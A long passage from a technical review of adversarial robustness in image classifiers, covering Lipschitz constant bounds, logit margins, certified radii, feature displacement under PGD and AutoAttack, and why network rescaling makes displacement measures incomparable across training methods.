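for every possible input difference Δx and every possible set of values b, where Δy is the difference in the network's output. The sum over neurons is never positive, so the first two terms together can't be negative. It follows that ‖Δy‖ ≤ √(1/F) · ‖Δx‖, and the largest F that works gives the tightest bound. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix be positive definite, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

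This accuracy takes much more computing time in deeper networks. For the random networks with 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP took about 4 seconds with 5 layers and 417 seconds with 25. Xu and Sivaranjani split the large problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, and also restrict it to a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, their method first bounds how far every neuron's input can move from its value at the ball's centre. A ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball, and 0 if it stays negative. These narrower slope ranges tighten the bound, which holds for every pair of points in the ball. The certificate can also cover only some consecutive layers, so it could bound the movement of the features h(x) rather than the logits.

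The upper bound can be nearly exact for very small balls. In a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 67.0. The tightest version of the method gave 12.2 at radius 5, 1.61 at radius 1/5 and 0.235 at radius 1/625. This last value matches, to three decimal places, the norm of the derivatives at the centre, which is a lower bound on the constant.

The bounds can still be very loose on larger balls. In a network with 60 layers, the same version gave a bound of 9.3 × 10¹¹ at radius 1/5 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at radius 1/25. Most of that drop probably came from the estimator rather than the network. A local bound can even exceed a global one. For a random network with 10 layers of 10 neurons, LipSDP gave a bound of 2.05 that holds for all inputs, while the tightest local version gave 4.62 for a ball of radius 1. The true local constant can't be above 2.05, so the local estimate was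 loose. When two networks have different certified bounds, some of the difference may therefore come from how loose each bound is.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a local Lipschitz constant from batches of random points in a ball around an image. At each point, it computes the gradient of the difference between two class scores. It keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and takes the upper end of that distribution as its estimate. The largest sampled norm would be a lower bound on the true constant, but the fitted value extrapolates beyond the samples and may be too high or too low. If a network is nearly flat across most of the ball, random sampling can miss the few steep places and make the estimate too small. Gradient masking can create this situation, so CLEVER can fail on the same networks on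 which gradient attacks fail.

### Certified constants and failure rates on MNIST

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested whether their local bounds agree with robustness. They trained two networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 128 units. One had standard training. The other, which they call robustly trained, was trained with Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Neither network was trained on attacked images, and both classified at least 98% of clean test images correctly.

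They ran a 40-step PGD attack on the test set with ℓ2 budgets from 1/256 to 1/2. Separately, they computed certified local constants at 20 randomly chosen points, using balls of the same sizes. Averaged over the 20 points, the results for four of the eight budgets are:

| Budget and radius | Standard: constant | Standard: failures | Regularised: constant | Regularised: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
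| 1/2 | 78.7 | 9.65% | 60.0 | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 2.48% | 55.5 | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 2.04% | 35.9 | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 1.95% | 7.4 | 1.87% |

The regularised network had a smaller mean constant and a lower failure rate than the standard network at every budget, but the size of the difference in constants did not track the size of the difference in failure rates. The constants differed most in relative terms at 1/256, where the failure rates were only 0.08 percentage points apart. At 1/2, the standard network failed more than twice as often, but its constant was only about 30% larger.

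At the smallest budgets, the failure rates level off just below 2%, close to the share of clean images these networks may get wrong, so most of those failures are probably mistakes the networks would make without an attack. At radius 1/2, the only budget in the table where the attack caused many failures, each network's certified constant was the same at all 20 points to four decimal places, so the estimate contained almost no local information.

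The comparison is also an easy test of the constant, because the penalty directly reduced the network's derivatives and was expected to make the constant smaller. Two networks also provide only one ranking, and both constants are upper bounds, so the order of the true constants is unproven. The bounds are still conservative. Dividing an image's margin by the constant guarantees the regularised network's label only within a mean radius of 0.012, although PGD at radius 0.5 fails on more than 95% of test images.

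### From large layer norms to low robustness

Because local constants are hard to compute, many researchers have tried to control the norms of individual layers instead. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, set out the reasoning behind this as a chain:

large layer norms → large global constant → large local constant near the data → changed prediction → low robustness

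They dispute the first two links. Against the first, they prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. This happens when one layer removes exactly what the next would amplify. With W₁ = diag(1000, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1000), the first layer passes on only the first input and the second layer uses only the second hidden unit, which is always zero, so the output is zero for every input. This network is useless as a classifier, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree in useful ones, judging by the random networks above.

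They argue against the second link by proving that a perfectly robust classifier can have an arbitrarily large global constant. The proof assumes that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. Consider a function that equals 1 on the balls of class 1, 2 on the balls of class 2 and so on. It is continuous on these balls because its value changes only across the gaps between classes. A sufficiently large neural network can approximate it to within 0.1 everywhere on the balls. If the predicted label is the whole number nearest to the output, this network has a robust accuracy of 100%.

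To make the constant large, Liang and Huang add two regions far from any image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so they use one cube with all values between 2 and 3 and another with all values between u and 4, where u is slightly above 3. They require outputs of about −1.1 in the first cube and 0.1 in the second. The approximation is within 0.1, so the outputs at the two nearest corners differ by at least 1. For 784-pixel images and u = 3.001, these corners are 0.028 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the global constant is at least 35.7. With u = 3.00001 it is at least 3,570, and it grows without limit as u approaches 3. The added regions don't affect any image or its ε-ball, so the robust accuracy stays at 100%.

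The separation assumption seems reasonable for ordinary image data. Liang and Huang cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that CIFAR-10 images are separated for ε much larger than typical attack budgets. But the theorem establishes only that a robust network exists. It gives no reason to think that training would produce such a network, or that the steepest regions of trained networks lie away from images.

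Their third link, from a large local constant to a changed prediction, may not hold either. The zigzagging feature above has a large local constant but hardly moves. Even when features move a long way, the order of the logits may not change.

### Layer norms in trained networks

Liang and Huang then tested the practical version of the claim on CIFAR-10. They trained four architectures without attacks and reduced the layer norms in several ways. Weight decay penalises large weights, singular value clipping caps a layer's spectral norm, and their own method, norm decay, adds the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of each layer to the loss. All the networks had practically no robust accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so the comparison uses AutoAttack at 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy without any of these methods and with the strongest setting in their main results:

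| Network | None | Weight decay | Clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

Robust accuracy fell in all 16 cases, while clean accuracy usually rose. Milder settings gave mixed results. ResNet-18 improved to 43.2% with clipping at 1.5, and to 44.1% with stricter clipping than in the table. VGG-11 reached 62.5% with mild ℓ1 norm decay. Differences of a few points probably mean little here, since even a weight decay of 0.00001 raised ResNet-18 from 37.0% to 40.9%.

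As norm decay reduced the norms of the convolutional and fully connected layers, those of the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew sharply, apparently compensating. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed factor, so it can restore the scale that the other layers have lost, and the total product of norms may have fallen less than intended. Liang and Huang therefore repeated the experiments with a cap on the batch normalisation layers. Robust accuracy again stayed close to that of the unregularised networks under mild settings and dropped under strong ones. For ResNet-18, it ranged from 34.3% to 39.6% with mild ℓ∞ norm decay and fell to 27.8% at the setting used in the table.

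Their second experiment is more directly relevant to comparing training methods. They trained the same four architectures in the standard way and with three defences: adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. They computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer. For a convolutional layer, this means summing the absolute values of the weights that feed each output channel and taking the largest sum.

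The layers of the robust networks had norms comparable to or larger than those of the standard networks. This was clearest in SENet-18, whose norms were especially large after the defences, both in the overall distribution and layer by layer. Yet the robust networks had much higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than the standard networks, which had almost none. Ranking these models by layer norms, on the assumption that smaller norms mean greater robustness, would have given no useful order or the wrong one.

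The experiment covers only layer norms. Liang and Huang conclude that local constants are what matters, but they did not measure them in the trained networks. Their results are compatible with Zhang, Liu and colleagues' finding that neurons move less after adversarial training, because weight matrices can be large even when small perturbations of real images do not move the features in the directions those matrices stretch most.

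### What remains of the case for small constants

The objections concern inferences from large norms and large constants, and most of the reasoning from small ones is sound. If every layer has a small norm, the product of the norms is small. That product is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on every local constant, and a local constant limits displacement. Neither of Liang and Huang's propositions contradicts this.

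A small certified local constant around the test images is thus good evidence that no allowed perturbation moves the features far. A large upper bound is only weak evidence of the opposite, because the bound may be loose or the feature map may be steepest at points that no allowed perturbation reaches. Layer norms and global constants are even less reliable for comparing models, since they can be large for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood of any image. Experiments on many models are needed to determine whether local estimates rank trained networks correctly in practice.

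Forcing the global constant down also limits what a model can fit. Liang and Huang give the example of 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with a constant of 1 can fit it well. They also ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network built from layers with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. It had 72.2% clean accuracy but only 8.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 constant of 1 still lets the logits move by up to 1.74 at that budget, which can change the label when the correct class has only a small lead.

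## Why the margin decides whether movement causes an error

A Lipschitz constant limits how far an attack can move the logits, but the predicted label changes only if the movement eliminates the logit margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Two models whose features move equally far can therefore have very different robust accuracies if their margins differ.

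Suppose an attack moves model A's features less than model B's. This implies smaller logit changes in A only if the two heads are equally sensitive, because a head with ten times larger weights needs only a tenth of the movement to change the logits by the same amount. Smaller logit changes imply fewer changed labels only if the margins are equal, and fewer changed labels imply higher robust accuracy only if both models classify the same number of clean images correctly. Comparing displacements alone does not show whether any of these three conditions holds.

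### When a linear head can change its prediction

Let y be the class that a model predicts for a clean image, j any other class, and w_y and w_j their rows in the head's weight matrix W. Write m_j for the clean lead of y over j in logits and Δh for h(x+δ) − h(x). Under attack, the lead becomes

m_j + (w_y − w_j) · Δh

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term can lower the lead by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖Δh‖. The prediction therefore can't flip to j as long as

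‖Δh‖ < m_j / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the clean feature vector to the boundary between y and j. If the feature vector moves less than the smallest of these distances over all classes j other than y, the label cannot change.

The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose class y leads class j by 2 points and class k by 3, with ‖w_y − w_j‖ = 1 and ‖w_y − w_k‖ = 3. The features must move by at least 2 to reach the boundary with j, but only by 1 to reach the boundary with k.

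The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the label to stay the same, because features can move a long way parallel to a boundary, or away from it, without causing an error.

### From feature space to a safe input radius

The Lipschitz inequality limits ‖Δh‖ to L · ‖δ‖, where L is the constant of the feature map. Putting this into the flip condition shows that no perturbation smaller than

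r(x) = min over j of m_j / (L · ‖w_y − w_j‖)

can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this formula to calculate a guaranteed radius around each image. A local constant also works, provided that it holds throughout a ball at least as large as the claimed radius.

Many published versions instead use the Lipschitz constant L_f of the whole vector of logits, which brings in an extra factor. Suppose an attack can move the logit vector by at most s. The worst it can do is lower the score of y and raise that of j. If s is an ℓ2 length, each score can move by s/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2 · s. If s is an ℓ∞ length, each score can move by the full s, so the lead shrinks by 2s. The safe radius is therefore

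ℓ2: margin / (√2 · L_f)

ℓ∞: margin / (2 · L_f)

The general factor for an ℓp norm is 2^((p−1)/p), which Luo and colleagues derive with Hölder's inequality. Abuduweili and Liu (2024) give both special cases in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still uses the general form. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) divide by 2 even though they mostly study ℓ2 attacks. This is consistent if they measure the change in the logits in ℓ∞, as their notation suggests, because the factor depends on the norm used for the logits, not the input.

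These versions can give different radii for the same network. For example, a network with a single input x and logits 5 + 3x and 3x always favors the first class by 5, so no perturbation can change the label. But the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the logit vector is 3√2, so the formula with √2 guarantees a radius of only 5/6. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) avoids this underestimate by bounding the constant of each logit difference, which is 0 in this example. Comparisons of two models' radii should therefore use the same version for both.

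Like the product of layer norms, the product L · ‖w_y − w_j‖ can overestimate how much a perturbation reduces the margin, because the head may give no weight to the direction in which the features move most. For linear features h(x) = Vx and a two-class head with weight vector u, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the exact ℓ2 radius as the margin divided by ‖Vᵀu‖. With V = diag(10, 0.1), u = (0, 1) and a margin of 1, this radius is 10, but dividing the margin by ‖V‖ · ‖u‖ gives 0.1.

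Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each simplification loosens the bound in a network with standard training. Their computed upper bound on L was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere, and that largest gradient was 1.13 times the local estimate. The smallest adversarial perturbation they found was still 1.82 times the radius computed from the local estimate. Better estimates of L would therefore remove most, but not all, of the looseness in this network.

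### A model that moves more and is safer

Take two models with ‖w_y − w_j‖ = 1 for every pair of classes and a budget of ε = 1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L of the features | 2 | 6 |
| Largest possible displacement at ε = 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 9 |
| Displacement needed to change the label | 1 | 9 |
| Safe input radius | 0.5 | 1.5 |

B's features can move three times as far as A's, yet only B has a guarantee at ε = 1. The missing guarantee does not prove that A fails. But suppose that these values hold for every test image, both models classify every clean image correctly, and the worst perturbation moves the features the full L · ε straight towards the nearest boundary. Then A has a robust accuracy of 0% and B has 100%, so ranking the models by displacement gives the wrong order.

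The head could produce the same reversal. If B's margin were also 1 but its ‖w_y − w_j‖ were 1/9, its features would still have to move by 9 to change the label.

A comparison across datasets suggests that such differences occur in trained networks. Finlay and colleagues measured each model's largest derivative norm over the test images and the median ℓ2 perturbation needed to cause an error. An ℓ2-adversarially trained ResNeXt-34 on CIFAR-10 had a norm of 5.22 and a median perturbation of 0.30. The same architecture with standard training on CIFAR-100 had a smaller norm, 1.89, but its median perturbation was only 0.047. Smaller margins among 100 classes are a likely reason, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

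Comparing the average margins of two models is not enough either. Suppose both models' features move by 2 towards the boundary on every image, and the boundary is 3 away on average. In one model, it is 3 away for every image, so no label changes. In the other, it is 1 away for half the images and 5 away for the rest, so half the labels change. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that the spread of margins can change during training even when accuracy does not. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and measured each image's distance to the decision boundary. The smallest distance kept rising while the average fell, even after the training error had reached zero.

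### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

A safe radius guarantees that the predicted label won't change, but that label may already be wrong. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) therefore sets the radius to zero for any input that the model already misclassifies. A model with 70% clean accuracy can't exceed 70% robust accuracy, however little its features move.

The extreme case is the constant feature map, which never moves under attack but is right for only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

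Training can push a network towards a constant function, which is useless as a classifier. Tsuzuku and colleagues train for a chosen radius c by adding √2 · c · L_f to the logits of all the wrong classes, so the network achieves a low loss only if the correct class leads by more than that amount. When c is extremely large, a constant function becomes the best solution because its L_f is zero, so nothing is added to the logits. They describe their method as interpolating between an expressive but very uneven function and a constant one.

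### Displacement and transfer to new tasks

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to pretrained networks in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. They studied linear probing, in which a developer keeps a pretrained feature map fixed and trains only a new linear head for another task. They asked how far the feature map's robustness limits the classifier's. They measured the feature map's robustness by its adversarial sensitivity (AS) score, which is the largest feature displacement within the perturbation budget, averaged over images.

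They prove a bound on the rise in loss under attack. For cross-entropy loss on a fixed set of images it is

average attacked loss − average clean loss ≤ 2 · (largest ‖w_i‖) · AS

A logit can change by at most ‖w_i‖ · ‖Δh‖, and cross-entropy can change by at most twice the largest change in any logit. Nern and colleagues extend the bound from a sample of n images to the population they came from by assuming that the loss never exceeds some value C and adding a sampling error of C · √(log(2/ρ)/(2n)). The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. They use a separate criterion for robust classification, which applies the flip condition to the largest displacement within the budget.

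They tested both results on two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, with new heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). One 20-step ℓ∞ PGD attack maximised the loss and another maximised the displacement. The budget was 8/255 for the network trained on CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for the one trained on ImageNet.

| Feature map | New task | AS score | Rise in loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
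|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

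The attack did not change the prediction for any image that met the criterion. This agrees with the theorem but does not certify robustness, since PGD can miss the largest displacement. The criterion missed many images that withstood the attack, identifying between 18% and 46% of them with the CIFAR-100 feature map. These shares are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 11.3%, 27.1% and 4.6% for the first three rows.

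The AS score predicted robust accuracy only when it differed widely between tasks. With the ImageNet feature map, the score rose from 2.75 to 53.2 across the three tasks and robust accuracy fell from 85.3% to zero. With the CIFAR-100 feature map, where the scores were closer together, CIFAR-10 had the lowest score but also the lowest robust accuracy and the largest drop from clean accuracy.

Like upper bounds on Lipschitz constants, the bound on the rise in loss ranks models reliably only if it is about equally loose for all of them. That condition failed here, since the bound was about 12 times the measured rise in the first row of the table and about 55 times in the fourth.

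When Nern and colleagues penalised the head's weights for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 feature map, the largest row norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The AS score stayed at 0.98 because the feature map had not changed. But a smaller rise in loss does not prove that robust accuracy improved. Halving every weight in a head without an offset halves the bound, but it also halves every margin, so the predicted labels stay the same with and without an attack.

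Displacement was a better guide to robust accuracy when the feature map stayed the same and the head hardly changed. Nern and colleagues blurred CIFAR-100 images to three increasing degrees and trained a new head each time. Each increase in blur raised the AS score, from 0.835 to 1.195 overall, and lowered robust accuracy, from 46.8% to 35.5%. The largest row norm of the head stayed between 3.31 and 3.42.

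In another test, robust accuracy fell even though the AS score improved, because clean accuracy also fell. Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to different sizes before passing them to the ImageNet network. With images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of 128 × 128, the AS score fell from 12.7 to 8.2, robust accuracy from 57% to 48%, and clean accuracy from 86% to 64%. The attack reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points at the smaller size and 29 at the larger, a difference too small to offset the 22-point drop in clean accuracy.

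They also compared linear probing with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and with training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. Both fine-tuning methods change the feature map. Each of the six combinations in the table has three models, which form three pairs, so there are 18 pairs that share a task and a budget. The model with the lower AS score had the higher robust accuracy in 13 of the 18. Three of the five exceptions came from Intel Image with the ImageNet network, where the robust accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points.

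The other two failures were between the two fine-tuning methods on the CIFAR-100 network. For example, on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning had an AS score of 8.93 and a robust accuracy of 3.9%, while training the head first gave 6.44 and 1.4%. The second model's features moved less, but its largest row norm was 4.42, compared with 1.31 for the first. Multiplying each AS score by this norm puts both pairs in the right order, but it reverses others and gets only 12 of the 18 pairs right overall. Correcting for the head is not enough when the margins also differ.

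The AS score measured before fine-tuning did not predict the robustness of the fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes the features. A developer would have to measure displacement again on the fine-tuned model.

### Variation and unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a model that trains against one set of perturbations, S, and then faces a larger set, T, that includes S. They define the variation of a feature map over a set of perturbations as

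V(h, T) = average over images of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the image that T allows. Displacement always starts from the clean image, whereas variation compares any two allowed images. For each image, the largest such distance lies between one and two times the largest displacement, by the triangle inequality.

Their theorem states that the loss under the worst attack in T exceeds the loss under the worst attack in S by at most

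ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and σ that of the head. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both lie in T, so their features can't be further apart than the variation allows. The bound promises a limited increase in loss when the attacker becomes stronger. It doesn't guarantee a low loss under the original attack or a high robust accuracy under either.

A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore look for a function that bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. They prove that a linear function of this kind exists for linear features under certain conditions, but leave the question open for neural networks. Across many checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, raising the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Adding ℓ∞ attacks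 at 8/255 to ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 increased it by a factor of up to 16.12. Low variation over the training attacks may therefore not help much against a very different kind of attack.

They then added variation as a penalty to adversarial training, measured on the logits in their main experiments. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, AutoAttack gave:

| Network | Penalty | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 12/255 |
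|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 85.93% | 49.86% | 28.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 72.73% | 49.94% | 35.11% |

The penalty helped at the larger budget. At the budget used in training, it reduced the WideResNet's drop in accuracy under attack from 36.1 to 22.8 points, but almost entirely by lowering clean accuracy, and robust accuracy hardly changed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

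### Confident predictions in unstable regions

Using the logit margin alone and ignoring displacement would also be a mistake. A larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger input margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Researchers call a model margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

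Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a point can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant. Their proof uses a two-class model with logits

f₁ = A − n · t and f₂ = 0

where t is the distance moved from the point in a chosen direction. At the point itself, the margin is A and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−A)). With A = 10, the loss is only 0.000045. The constant n can be any positive number, and the local Lipschitz constant is at least n.

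The theorem does not show that the point is easy to attack. Here the label changes at a distance of exactly A/n, the ratio of the margin to the constant, and neither alone determines this distance. An attack with budget ε therefore succeeds only if n is greater than A/ε. With A = 10 and ε = 0.5, a large slope of 15 is not enough for the attack to succeed, but with a slope of 1,000 it succeeds after a movement of just over 0.01.

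The theorem also does not establish how often such points occur in trained networks. Asante and colleagues offer indirect evidence from adversarial training that attacks only 20% of the images in each batch. On CIFAR-10, choosing these images by their margins gave 31.92% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, no better than the 31.95% from choosing them at random. Choosing the images whose logits changed most relative to their pixels under ordinary alterations, such as flips and crops, gave 38.49%. However, the baselines were weak. Adversarial training on every image reached only 36.09%, well below the 47.47% that Dai and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for a similar network at the same budget.

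## Why training methods make the norms incomparable

The flip condition compares how far the features move with how far they would have to move to change the label. Both distances are measured in the same feature space, so the scale of that space cancels out. A displacement reported on its own is not corrected for scale, so its size depends partly on architecture and training choices that may have nothing to do with robustness.

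### Different displacements from the same classifier

Take a network whose feature map ends in a ReLU layer with weights V and offsets c, followed by a linear head. If u is the input to that layer, then

h = ReLU(Vu + c) and logits = Wh + b

Now multiply V and c by 10 and divide W by 10. The ReLU of ten times a number is ten times its ReLU, so every feature becomes ten times larger and the smaller head weights cancel the change exactly:

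(W/10) · ReLU(10Vu + 10c) + b = W · ReLU(Vu + c) + b

The new network gives every image, clean or attacked, the same logits and pixel gradients as the old one, so PGD finds the same perturbations. Robust accuracy is identical at every budget, but feature displacement is ten times larger. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map and the distance to each decision boundary in feature space also grow tenfold, so the safe input radius doesn't change.

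*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rescaling does not change a two-layer network's loss under the worst perturbation. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out that the same rescaling works on any two adjacent layers of a ReLU network of any depth.

Relative displacement solves this problem, because the displacement and the length of the clean feature vector both grow tenfold. But each ReLU neuron can have its own factor, which multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and offset and divides its outgoing weights, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses the same symmetry and extends its results to networks with pooling and skip connections. Rescaling neurons by different factors changes both relative displacement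 and the angle between the clean and attacked features.

Suppose an attack moves the two features of a small network from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The table shows what happens to the measures when one rewrites the network, adjusting the head each time so that all logits stay the same:

| Change to the network | Clean features | Attacked features | Displacement (ℓ2) | Relative displacement | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
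| None | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.71 | 18.4° |
| Both features × 10 | (10, 10) | (10, 20) | 10 | 0.71 | 18.4° |
| First feature × 10 | (10, 1) | (10, 2) | 1 | 0.10 | 5.6° |
| Second feature × 10 | (1, 10) | (1, 20) | 10 | 1.00 | 2.9° |
| Extra feature fixed at 100 | (1, 1, 100) | (1, 2, 100) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6° |
| Four copies of each feature | four 1s, four 1s | four 1s, four 2s | 2 | 0.71 | 18.4° |

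All six networks have the same robust accuracy. Multiplying the second feature by 10 raises the relative displacement by 40% but cuts the angle to less than a sixth of its original size, so the features can appear less steady by one measure and steadier by the other.

The extra feature comes from a neuron with incoming weights of zero and an offset of 100, so its output is always 100 and no attack can change it. The head gives it a weight of zero, but it still lengthens the feature vector, which makes the relative displacement about 70 times smaller. A larger constant could make the relative displacement arbitrarily small. The constant shrinks cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, in the same way. Subtracting the average feature vector before measuring would remove the constant, but not a feature that equals 0 for half the images and 200 for the other half, does not change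 under attack and has no weight in the head.

The last row shows the effect of feature dimension alone. With k copies of each feature, the ℓ2 displacement grows by a factor of √k, so a wider network can have a larger displacement without being any easier to attack.

The scale of logit margins is also arbitrary, since multiplying W and b by the same positive number changes every margin without changing any predicted label. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) raised this objection to an earlier robustness score based on the divergence between output probabilities, because larger weights can change that divergence dramatically even when the predictions stay the same. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues that a good Lipschitz bound should likewise be unaffected by rescaling.

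### How the loss and normalisation set the scale

These rewritings matter in practice because training methods arrive at different scales. The loss function is one reason they do. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit margin grows and never reaches zero, so on correctly classified images training can always lower it further by enlarging the features, the head or both. Squared error compares the logits with fixed targets, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Logits that match these targets have a margin of 1 and a loss of zero, and doubling them would raise the loss.

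Weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, determines how the network divides this scale between the features and the head. Suppose the last hidden layer's weights and offsets have a norm of 20 and the head's weights a norm of 5, so their squares sum to 425. Halving the features and doubling the head changes neither the classifier nor its loss before weight decay, but it makes both norms 10 and lowers the sum to 200, the smallest value any such rescaling can reach. The best division is the same for every positive λ, since λ multiplies both squared norms.

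Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, measured the scale that training produces as the average length of the clean feature vector once the features of each class had contracted almost to a single point. To reach this stage, Rupa trained each network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared error. In fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a fivefold increase in weight decay changed the average length only from 1.04 to 0.98. The average length fell from 1.24 to 1.13 to 1.08 as width rose from 128 to 256 to 512, so widening did not have the effect that adding exact copies has.

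The loss and the architecture had much larger effects. With cross-entropy alone, the average length was still about ten times greater after 600 epochs. The difference between the fully connected network and a ResNet-20 ranged from 22.7% to 458%, depending on the dataset. When Rupa multiplied the features of trained networks by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their length returned to the same value. The networks are small and most settings had three runs, but the results suggest that the scale of a trained network is a product of the training recipe. Two recipes can therefore give different scales even if they give the same robustness.

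Lipschitz bounds also depend on the loss. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained DenseNets with cross-entropy and with squared error between the output probabilities and the targets. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 93.3% and 93.1%. On all three datasets they tested, squared error gave smaller upper bounds for the convolutional layers, by up to a factor of three.

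Saito and Roy took the smaller bounds as support for greater robustness, but the size of any gain is unclear from their attacks. At a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, the squared-error network kept 60.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 4.1% for the cross-entropy network. Under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that they ran with 10 larger steps, the squared-error network kept only 24.0% and the cross-entropy network 4.2%. The squared-error network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 24.0%, and PGD missed many successful perturbations, likely because of gradient masking. With two classes, the slope of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to the wrong class's probability, but the slope of squared error on probabilities shrinks with the square of that probability, which can leave almost no gradient for an attack to follow.

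*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) found that Lipschitz bounds were only marginally lower with squared error than with cross-entropy in a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. A factor of three therefore doesn't convert between the two losses in general. In the same experiment, the cross-entropy network's Lipschitz constant was much smaller when measured after the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Softmax never changes which class scores highest, so the predicted labels and the robust accuracy stayed the same.

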